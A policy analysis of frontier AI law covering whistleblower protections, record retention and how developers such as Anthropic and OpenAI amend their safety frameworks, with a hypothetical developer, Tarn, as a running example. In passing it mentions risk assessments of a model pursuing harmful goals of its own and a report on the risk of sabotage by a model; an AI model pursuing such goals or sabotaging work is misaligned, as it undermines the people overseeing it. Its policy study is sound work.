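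SB 315 also added a clause to the Whistleblower Act that prohibits retaliation against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. Unlike the older clauses, it doesn't specify who must receive the report, such as a government agency or a supervisor, so it might protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. The clause takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins a year later, so until then employees will have few violations of a framework to report under Illinois law.

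New York's final RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bans false statements but has no whistleblower provision. Employees have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law (New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or who refuse to take part in such conduct.

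For many people at an AI company, New York's old, general statute is better than California's new, specialised one, but it has disadvantages. Before going to a public body, New York employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the company would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. California's section does not require employees to tell a supervisor first. New York also does not require an anonymous internal channel, and an employee who sues without any legal or factual basis may have to pay the employer's costs.

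The European Union's AI Act relies on the existing Whistleblowing Directive. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* explains that the directive covers almost anyone who deals with a company professionally, including suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers and outside evaluators. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If someone who reported later suffers harm at work, the company must prove that it was not retaliation. The directive also protects people who go public when other channels fail.

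The directive protects reports of infringements, so in principle it has the same gap as section 1102.5. The gap is smaller in practice because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a company that ignores a serious danger has probably broken the law. Signatories of the Code of Practice also commit to telling their workers each year about their whistleblower policy, and to not retaliating against workers who take information about systemic risk to the authorities.

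### The federal proposals

Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. One of them, Chris Coons, said he had long worried that technology companies knew much more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers and the public did (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company that develops or uses AI, whatever its size. It would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and managers about violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who won a case would get the job back and twice the lost pay. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

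Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support enacting the bill with several changes. They would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite any cosmetic response as a defence. This seems right, though the problem may be smaller than they suggest. The bill also protects reports of what a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so an employee who reasonably thought the response inadequate should be protected even if a court later disagreed.

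They also object that the bill covers only violations of federal law. The frameworks that developers must now follow exist under state law, so the bill would not protect an employee who reported that Tarn had broken its framework unless the breach also involved a substantial danger.

Gitau and colleagues also want to protect people at independent organisations that test models before release. These testers may see a company hide a bad result, but the bill may not cover them, because it defines an employer as someone who pays for the work and they often work through unpaid partnerships. Illinois's yearly audits will make this a larger problem, since many of the people best able to notice a broken promise will not work for the company that made it.

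In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections. If the draft's three-year freeze on state laws suspended section 1107.1, California employees could lose their specific protection for reporting catastrophic dangers and would have to rely on whatever Congress put in its place. Section 1102.5, which also covers federal law, would still protect employees who report breaches of the draft's federal framework duty.

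### Three people at one company

Suppose three people work on Tarn's newest model: an evaluator who tests it for biological risks, an engineer who keeps the computing clusters running, and a self-employed specialist whom Tarn hires for six months to try to get past the model's safeguards.

Each of them learns that Tarn gave its outside testers 12 days with the model after promising 20, which breaks its framework. They also learn that the model scored just below Tarn's threshold for stricter safeguards. The framework therefore allows its release, but all three have good reason to think the model could help a small group start a pandemic. The table shows whether the law would protect each of them for telling the relevant state or federal authorities, once all the state duties are in force.

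| Who reports what | California | Illinois | New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, broken promise | Yes | Yes | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | Probably not |
| Evaluator, lawful danger | Yes | Yes | Yes, and perhaps directly if the danger is imminent | Yes, if Tarn has not responded appropriately |
| Engineer, broken promise | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Yes | As for the evaluator | Probably not |
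| Engineer, lawful danger | Only if the engineer counts as a covered employee | Yes, under the general law | As for the evaluator | As for the evaluator |
| Contractor, broken promise | Probably not | Only if the law treats the contractor as an employee | As for the evaluator | Probably not |
| Contractor, lawful danger | Probably not | Only if the law treats the contractor as an employee | As for the evaluator | As for the evaluator |

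The engineer's position in California is the most uncertain. If the job includes guarding the model's weights, the engineer can fairly argue that they are a covered employee. Otherwise, the engineer could look for a legal violation connected to the danger. For example, if Tarn's system card misleadingly describes the biological risk as negligible, that statement may be illegal, and any employee can report it. But if Tarn has described the risk accurately and decided to accept it, the engineer may have no protection for warning the attorney general.

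In California, the contractor is the least protected of the three, despite having spent six months trying to defeat the safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee, but a contractor who relied on that would be risking their career. Moving the whole project to New York would protect all three people for both reports.

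### Why California's protection is so narrow

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators narrowed this definition between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the final weeks of bargaining with the industry. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name those involved. Anthropic gave the office what a spokesman called "technical assistance", but that does not show which companies asked for the narrower definition.

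Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly, and that frontier companies were worried about their trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets is legitimate, since a competitor could save months of work by learning how a company trained its latest model.

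But the concern better supports limiting who receives reports than limiting who makes them. Section 1107.1 protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Officials who pass a report on must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. Section 1102.5 already lets every employee report lawbreaking to the government, although it does not protect employees who breach trade-secret confidentiality. Legislators could have let an engineer report a possible pandemic to the same officials, with the same exception for trade secrets.

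Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, protects engineers and sales staff as well as safety researchers when they report a breach of the framework, a misleading system card or an unreported incident. It is the best reply to critics who say that SB 53 excludes most of the workforce, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies. It does not protect contractors, or employees outside SB 53's covered group who want to report a danger that breaks no law.

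Critics also think the penalties are too weak to deter anyone. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The total deterrent is larger than the fine, because an employee's lawsuit could cost the company much more and a temporary court order could embarrass it. But the employee still has to do most of the enforcement, probably while looking for a new job. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the federal bill should allow fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

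Another criticism is that California does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if reporting elsewhere had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. Some limit of this kind makes sense, because nobody can take back a published recipe for a pathogen. But an employee can warn the public that a company ignored its own tests without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

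Without such a rule, SB 53 might not have helped Kokotajlo much. It prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to officials or managers, but a contract that only forbids public criticism appears to fall outside that ban. The federal bill's remedies would not clearly protect his equity either. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly, because the case law on unvested shares is unsettled and shares can make up much of a senior employee's pay.

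Officials also need to be able to act on a report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. Even if the evaluator kept her job after warning of a danger that broke no law, the model could still go on sale. Bullock and Arnold had recommended a secure government office or hotline for AI disclosures, with procedures for acting on them. California instead relies on a general hotline, whose staff may have no way to judge a claim about viruses.

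### Reported retaliation and use of the channels

Evidence of retaliation over AI safety is hard to interpret because companies nearly always give another reason for their actions. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. It is unclear from the published accounts who is right.

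Even if her account is correct, section 1107.1 would probably have helped her only if she had reported a violation of SB 53, since harm to children from a consumer product is not one of the catastrophic risks the act covers. Section 1102.5 might have protected her if she had reasonable cause to believe the launch would break another law. The burden of proof matters a great deal in a case like this, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

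Some evidence also indicates that employees do not know how to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for stronger protections, has been surveying people at frontier companies. One American respondent did not know the company's whistleblowing procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. The initiative says very few respondents trusted the government to handle a complex report quickly and competently. It has published no figures for this, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried, so these findings are only suggestive.

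From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymized totals of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. It will be the first official measure of how often people use section 1107.1, but it will leave out complaints that stayed in a company's internal channel and reports from everyone else under section 1102.5. A low total could mean that companies resolve concerns internally, that few employees have concerns, or that employees are afraid to report them.

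## What must be kept for five years, and whether that is enough

An employee's report is often their word against the company's, and the company holds the documents that could settle it. Suppose an evaluator at Tarn reports in May 2027 that outside testers had 12 days with a model instead of the 20 promised in Tarn's framework. In June, Tarn publishes a new framework that promises only "adequate time". An investigator who later checks Tarn's website would find a promise the company may well have kept, so they would need the version that applied in May.

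Keeping unredacted copies also lets investigators check redactions. Tarn might black out its threshold for biological risk and explain that publishing it would help attackers. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true or the threshold was merely embarrassing, but an investigator with the original text can.

Old records can also clear a company. If Tarn's testing logs show that the testers had access for 20 days, the evaluator was mistaken. If Tarn dismissed her and she sued under section 1107.1, the company would need its own files to prove that it had independent reasons for dismissing her.

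### What each text preserves

Anthropic's 2025 proposal would require companies to keep "copies of SDFs and updates". The public version of a framework may be redacted, so a copy presumably means the full document that staff follow, although the proposal doesn't specify this. The duty covers every version of the framework, redacted or not, but it doesn't cover system cards, so a company could redact a test result from a system card and delete the original the next day.

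California's SB 53 covers system cards but has a different gap. According to AGORA's copy of the act, a developer that redacts a published framework or transparency report must "retain the unredacted information for five years". The clause does not require a company that publishes its whole framework to keep the old text after replacing it. This gap is less serious because anyone can save a public web page, whereas unpublished material can be kept only by the company.

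In July 2025, the bill's five-year retention rule also covered reports on the risks of a developer's internal use of its models, according to a hearing analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Developers would have had to publish those reports. Under the final act, they instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and the retention clause covers only redactions in published documents. It does not require developers to keep the full assessments behind the summaries.

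New York's law lost much more. Its first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, the equivalent of a framework, with records and dates of every revision. The developer also had to record its tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to keep all of this for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could read the protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them.

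Much of this came from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill imposed the same two duties, and a third for audit reports.

The amended RAISE Act uses California's clause instead, dropping the duty to keep test records and officials' express right to see the unredacted document. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact" after the amendment, which is fair for the publication duties but not for record-keeping.

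Illinois has the same rule as California for redacted information, but it requires developers to keep audit reports for longer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, a large developer keeps the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and METR both paraphrase this as "the model". But an audit examines a company's compliance, and the company may have several models. If "a frontier model" means any of them, a developer that always has one deployed can never discard an audit report.

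The audit report should be a good starting point for a later investigation, because it must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The evidence itself may be harder to find. A developer can forbid its auditor to take notes or to copy, keep or remove materials, so the only complete set may be in the developer's files, and the act does not require the developer to keep it. Illinois does require the developer to store the full report for years, but it does not clearly entitle state officials to read it, since they receive a redacted version and their right to ask for access is also subject to redactions.

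The European Code has the broadest rules. Under the European Commission's safety chapter, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of each model for at least 10 years after placing it on the market. These descriptions must cover the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations. The AI Office can ask to see them. For serious incidents, signatories must keep the information they gather for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. The Code requires records in advance because information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident.

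The Code sets no period for keeping old Safety and Security Frameworks. This matters less than it would in America, because the AI Office receives the framework and so has a copy the company cannot delete.

### Five years from when?

Suppose Tarn has only one frontier model. It releases the model in America and Europe on 15 January 2026 and publishes its first framework the same day, with one paragraph redacted. It replaces the framework on 15 June 2027. The model is involved in a serious incident on 10 August 2030. Tarn withdraws the model on 30 September and completes its last document about the incident on 20 November.

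| Rule | What Tarn must keep | When it could destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | The first framework | 15 January 2031, or 15 June 2032 |
| SB 53 | The redacted paragraph | 15 January 2031, or 15 June 2032 |
| RAISE Act, final version | The redacted paragraph | 1 January 2032, or 15 June 2032 |
| RAISE Act, first version, had it stayed in force | The full framework, its revision history and the test records | 30 September 2035 |
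| SB 315 | An audit report from 2028 | 30 September 2035 |
| EU Code, incidents | The last document on the incident | 20 November 2035 |
| EU Code, evaluations and mitigations | The detailed descriptions | 15 January 2036 |

The first three rows have two dates because neither the proposal nor SB 53 specifies when the five years begin, and New York's law copies California's in leaving this out. The period could start when Tarn publishes the document or when Tarn replaces it. New York's earlier date is a year after California's because New York's law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so Tarn cannot have redacted anything under it before then. The Illinois audit concerns Tarn's second framework because the first was gone before audits began.

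The missing start date could determine whether a record still exists when investigators need it. Suppose they discover in March 2031 that someone used the model's advice to prepare a biological attack, and they want to know what the redacted paragraph said when Tarn decided to release the model. If the five years ran from publication, Tarn could have lawfully destroyed the paragraph two months earlier. If Tarn kept the model on the market until 2032, it could have destroyed the record while people were still using the model.

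Illinois avoids this problem for audit reports by starting the five years only when deployment ends. That works less well for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer may stop offering it, but other people's copies will keep working, and some could cause harm long after the five years are up.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained a similar rule, which would have made companies keep earlier versions of a model's technical documentation for 10 years after withdrawing the model. The final version, the Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, counts the 10 years from the day the company places the model on the market. For Tarn, the period therefore ends in January 2036 instead of September 2040. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the change gives less protection to the records of models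 that people use for a long time.

### Records that no clause names

None of these texts expressly requires a developer to keep its raw test results, meaning the individual answers and scores behind a published summary. Suppose Tarn's system card reports that volunteers completed 1.8 times as many steps with the model's help as without it. An investigator would need every volunteer's score to find out whether staff had left out a few with inconvenient results. The EU's "detailed description" of evaluations and results comes closest, but a description can repeat the summary's mistake. New York's first version might have covered some of the raw data, since it required information on specific results as well as methods.

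Also, no clause requires a developer to keep a snapshot, a stored copy of the model exactly as it was when staff tested it. Developers often change models after release, and even perfect instructions for repeating a test are of limited use if the tested version no longer exists.

No clause names internal messages, which are often the best evidence of what managers knew. Signatories of the EU Code must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, but the Code doesn't say for how long. They can wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it, by which time some of it may be gone.

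SB 53 similarly doesn't expressly require a large developer to keep the reports that reach its anonymous channel, or its responses to them. If a manager blocks an employee's promotion three years after the employee made a report, the company may no longer have the document that would connect the two events.

Other legal duties cover some of these records. SB 53 leaves obligations under other laws in place, and American companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. That can include messages, test data and perhaps the model itself. But this duty is little help to an investigator who arrives years later, because a company that routinely deleted old files before it had reason to expect a lawsuit has usually done nothing wrong.

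A developer can also commit to keeping records in its own framework. If Tarn promises there to keep raw test results for seven years and staff delete them after three, Tarn has broken its framework and could face a fine under SB 53. This promise might be easier to enforce than the act's own retention rule, because destroying the unredacted information is not among the failures that the act says can lead to a fine. The attorney general could argue that a redacted document complies with the law only if the developer keeps the original, but a court might disagree. The final New York and Illinois laws also leave retention off their lists of failures that can lead to a fine. New York's first version allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first breach of any of its transparency duties, including retention.

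### Whether to keep more, for longer

In some established fields, the retention period follows the limitation period, the time within which the government can bring a case. In April 2024, for example, the US Congress extended the limitation period for certain sanctions violations from five years to 10. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then extended its record-keeping rule to match, as its *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) explains. Without that change, a company could have destroyed its records in year six and faced a case in year nine, when neither side could prove much.

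SB 53's findings do not explain why the legislature chose five years. The act sets no limitation period of its own, so California's general rules determine how long the attorney general has to sue. Even if that time is shorter than five years, old records would still be useful after a catastrophe, because people would want to know which test had missed the danger.

European rules against money laundering require banks to keep records and later to delete them. According to a comment to OFAC, banks must delete records of transactions with regular clients five years after the business relationship ends, because the EU regards them as personal data. The Illinois period similarly starts when deployment ends. AI developers could also keep too much personal data, because test records can contain volunteers' results and incident records can contain users' private conversations. The EU Code's retention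 rule for incidents is subject to other EU law, which can include data protection law.

Cost is a weak objection to keeping most of these records. Another commenter asked OFAC for more time to acquire storage, and the office replied that six months had been enough. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Storing it for five years would cost $3,000 at $25 per terabyte a month, roughly the price of ordinary cloud storage. Keeping all users' conversations with a model would cost far more, but investigators examining the developer's tests would rarely need them.

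The security objection is stronger, because anyone who steals a snapshot has the whole model, and test transcripts may contain the instructions that testers were trying to draw out. A developer must already protect the weights while the model is on sale, and an encrypted copy kept offline should be easier to guard than one answering users' questions. Still, each extra year of storage gives thieves more time to try, so a rule on snapshots should probably cover only released versions and let developers store them offline.

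Developers can protect trade secrets by restricting who can read the records, so secrecy is a poor reason to destroy them. Competitors learn nothing from a file that stays in Tarn's own archive. A developer could also send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents, but could later check that the document the company handed over was the original.

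Requiring companies to keep every internal message could backfire, because employees who expect a lawyer to read their words may stop writing down their doubts. A narrower rule would cover the full framework, its revision history, detailed test results and the written decision to release the model. New York's first version required roughly this, except for the written decision. The longer period also seems acceptable to the industry, at least for audit reports. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of SB 315, which requires audit reports to be kept for the length of deployment plus five years.

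New York could recover part of what it gave up without a new statute. The amended law, in the New York State Senate's text, lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The state would then have its own dated copies even if a company did not keep its own. It is less clear that the office could restore the duty to keep test records, because this power concerns reporting and publication.

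## How a framework is changed after it is published

An archive can be used to prove that Tarn replaced "20 business days" with "adequate time", but it can't prevent the change. If a developer may rewrite its framework whenever it likes, it can drop any promise it no longer wants to keep. Governments can also change what every framework must cover or which companies have to write one.

### Rules for amending a framework

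On revisions, Anthropic's 2025 proposal required only that a framework describe how the company would modify it, while California and Europe require more.

| | Anthropic's 2025 proposal | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | None required | At least once a year | At least once a year, and sooner if something has undermined the framework |
| Reasons for a change | None required | A published justification for material changes | A log of what changed and why |
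| Who receives the new text | The public, with no deadline | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days |
| Limits on the new text | The seven minimum standards | The ten topics | It must be state of the art and have measurable risk tiers |

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the 30-day publication period begins when the developer makes a "material modification", so a developer can apparently work under new rules for a month before outsiders see them. The act does not define "material". A developer that made a change like Google DeepMind's, from "2x" to "historical rates", might call it a clarification and publish no justification. The attorney general would then have to persuade a court that the change was material.

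The European review covers a company's adherence to its framework as well as the framework itself, while SB 53's yearly review covers only the document. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which follows the Code closely, the developer updates its framework when changes could undermine either the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. A company that kept missing its own testing deadlines would have to examine why.

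None of these texts allows anyone outside the company to block a change before it takes effect. The AI Office comes closest, since it could conclude that a weakened framework no longer satisfies the Code, but the developer might already have released a model under the weakened framework by then. California's attorney general cannot object to an amendment merely because it is lenient.

A company's own rules determine how its framework is changed internally. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The trust can demand an external review of a risk report and can reject the reviewers Anthropic picks, but it has no veto over changes to the policy.

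### What companies have changed

Anthropic is the easiest company to study because it logs its revisions. It published four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has since completed or changed. However, in May 2026 the company's website had copies with marked edits for several small revisions but not for the February rewrite, which changed the most.

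The table describes three of Anthropic's changes and one of OpenAI's. In each case the company published the new text on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

| Change | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test again after three months of improvements to a model | Test again after six months | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing |
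| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only models rated "Medium" or lower after safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival's release could change the overall risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security for its riskier models must stop all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state | Criminals were likelier to get past a model's refusals than to steal it |
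| Anthropic, February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay is required only in two situations that depend on competitors | A company that paused alone would let less careful ones take the lead |

The first of these followed a breach. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its update notes that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It had also failed to design one set of tests to establish a required sixfold safety margin below the next threshold. The new policy extended the limit, and rushed tests can easily miss what a model can do, which is a reason to allow more time. The policy also dropped the margin, because the company thought the science was too immature to support a precise figure. A critic could accuse Anthropic of removing the rules it had broken, but outsiders would probably never have learned of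 the three-day delay if the company hadn't reported it.

OpenAI said it would use its exception only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly admitting that it was adjusting its requirements, and checking that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met these conditions. In the same revision, it stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of risk and said its usage rules and other policies would cover it.

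### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

In its first policy (2023), Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if it could not meet its safety requirements. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

The commitment always had an exception, which widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could loosen them if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

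Anthropic's framework previously began from strict future safeguards that the company might lower if competitors did not match them. The February 2026 rewrite begins from weaker safeguards and promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equal. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless.

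Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report describes the highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

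In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that it is better to abandon a promise openly than to break it quietly later, but objects that people relied on Anthropic's promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were vague, a senior Anthropic researcher replied that they were very clear and that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

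Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, but came to see it more favourably because the company kept its existing safeguards, added regular risk reports, and avoided arguing that a dangerous release added little to the overall risk. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

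Anthropic's reasons explain why it might be unwise to pause alone, but not why the company let so many people believe for more than two years that it would. They are also reasons for a law that binds competitors, since a company that can't keep a promise alone may be able to keep it if its rivals must do the same. Williams and Freund say that, by its own logic, Anthropic must push harder for such rules, and in June 2026 it proposed giving governments power over releases.

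SB 53 was already in force in February, but it probably did not require Anthropic to justify these changes. The pause commitment was in the voluntary policy, and the duty to justify changes applies to the separate compliance framework. The act also limits what a company can remove from that framework. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy without explaining why. It could not safely drop them from its compliance framework, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

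### Moving a threshold as a model approaches it

The most serious worry about revision is that a developer will lower a standard just before it would have to meet it. Zhu found that most significant changes weakened existing commitments, but a company might weaken a rule years before it mattered. The timing of particular changes is therefore better evidence of last-minute weakening.

Anthropic relaxed its rule on insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections that the rule governed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company's security would have met the older version. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that amateurs seeking weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal one. That is plausible for a single amateur, but a thief could publish a stolen model for everyone. Anthropic applied the protections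 as a precaution, which counts against the suspicion that it relaxed the rule because it could not meet it. It also posted a note on the change the same day, sooner than SB 53 would require, so the law's rule on amendments would have made no difference.

Anthropic was even closer to a threshold in February, when it rewrote its policy and removed the threshold. Under the earlier policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The public lost less than this sequence suggests,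 because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then narrowed the higher threshold. In April it specified that the overall progress of AI had to double, not just its researchers' productivity. The difference is large. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, two years' progress in one is equivalent to multiplying it by 81. In July the company added that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace was steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. For example, if AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, the pace would stay the same and the threshold would not be met.

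In May Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents. Under the new wording, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet. Anthropic disclosed the changes to both thresholds in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

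*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model met the threshold by itself. The statement counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company could have redefined the threshold again instead. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as current.

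One explanation is that the consequences had become milder. Under the rewritten policy, a company at this threshold has to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of its critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish a risk report that an outsider reviews. It has to stop only if one of the two situations involving competitors arises. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason never to admit reaching a high threshold, because the admission could have forced a pause. The rewrite may therefore have made the company more candid, though a misleading statement in a prospectus can also be very expensive.

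### An amendment in launch week

Suppose Tarn has adopted the more specific of its two drafts. In that draft, Tier 2 begins at a ratio of 2, and a Tier 2 model needs 20 business days of outside testing before release.

On Monday 1 March 2027 the trial ends with a ratio of 2.3. Tarn has announced a launch for Friday, and the extra testing would delay it by about three weeks. On Wednesday the board raises the threshold to 2.5, which takes the model out of Tier 2. Tarn releases it on Friday with ordinary safeguards.

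SB 53 would have stopped Tarn from ignoring the old threshold, because a large developer must comply with its framework. The act also makes the change difficult to hide. Tarn must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by Friday, and a summary that left out the trial could be misleading. If the old framework is still on Tarn's website, readers can compare the 2.3 with the published threshold of 2. Tarn must publish the new framework and its justification by 2 April. If it claims that new research prompted the change, but internal emails show that the launch date did, it may have made an illegal false statement. Any employee could report this with legal protection.

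The act does not prevent the board from raising the threshold, and nobody has to approve the justification. Tarn could write that it now considered the old figure too cautious, and if it honestly and reasonably believed this, the attorney general would have little basis for challenging the change.

It is also unclear which threshold applied on Friday. The attorney general could argue that a developer has to comply with the framework it has published, so the old text applied until Tarn replaced it on its website. Tarn would reply that the act allows 30 days to publish a modification already "made", which makes sense only if changes can take effect before they are published. Tarn's reading fits the act's wording a little better, but the attorney general's fits its purpose.

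In Europe, Tarn would have to send the AI Office the new text and its reasons by 10 March, which is also after the release. The Code would still give the office more to assess, because it separately requires the developer to find the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. Tarn could not meet that requirement just by redefining a tier.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company updates it, so Tarn could have promised in its framework never to apply a weaker threshold to a model already in testing. Breaking that promise would violate the act. But the board could delete the promise one day and raise the threshold the next. The framework could prevent this by also delaying changes to the promise itself, but few companies would volunteer for such a delay.

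A legislature could impose the same rule on all developers. Stricter changes would take effect at once, and weaker ones would apply only to models whose testing began after the developer published the change. Developers would still choose their own tests and thresholds. The rule would sometimes hold back a safe model, for instance if the practice task turned out to be much easier than real laboratory work. The law could allow an exception when an independent evaluator agreed that the original test was faulty.

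### When governments change what the law covers

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which all concern who is covered. The department has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten topics or the rules on amendments.

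The department must also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier" of development. If the leading companies use ten times as much computation, it might recommend raising the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^27. The law would then no longer cover models of the size that worried legislators in 2025, although they would be no less dangerous and many more companies could afford to build them.

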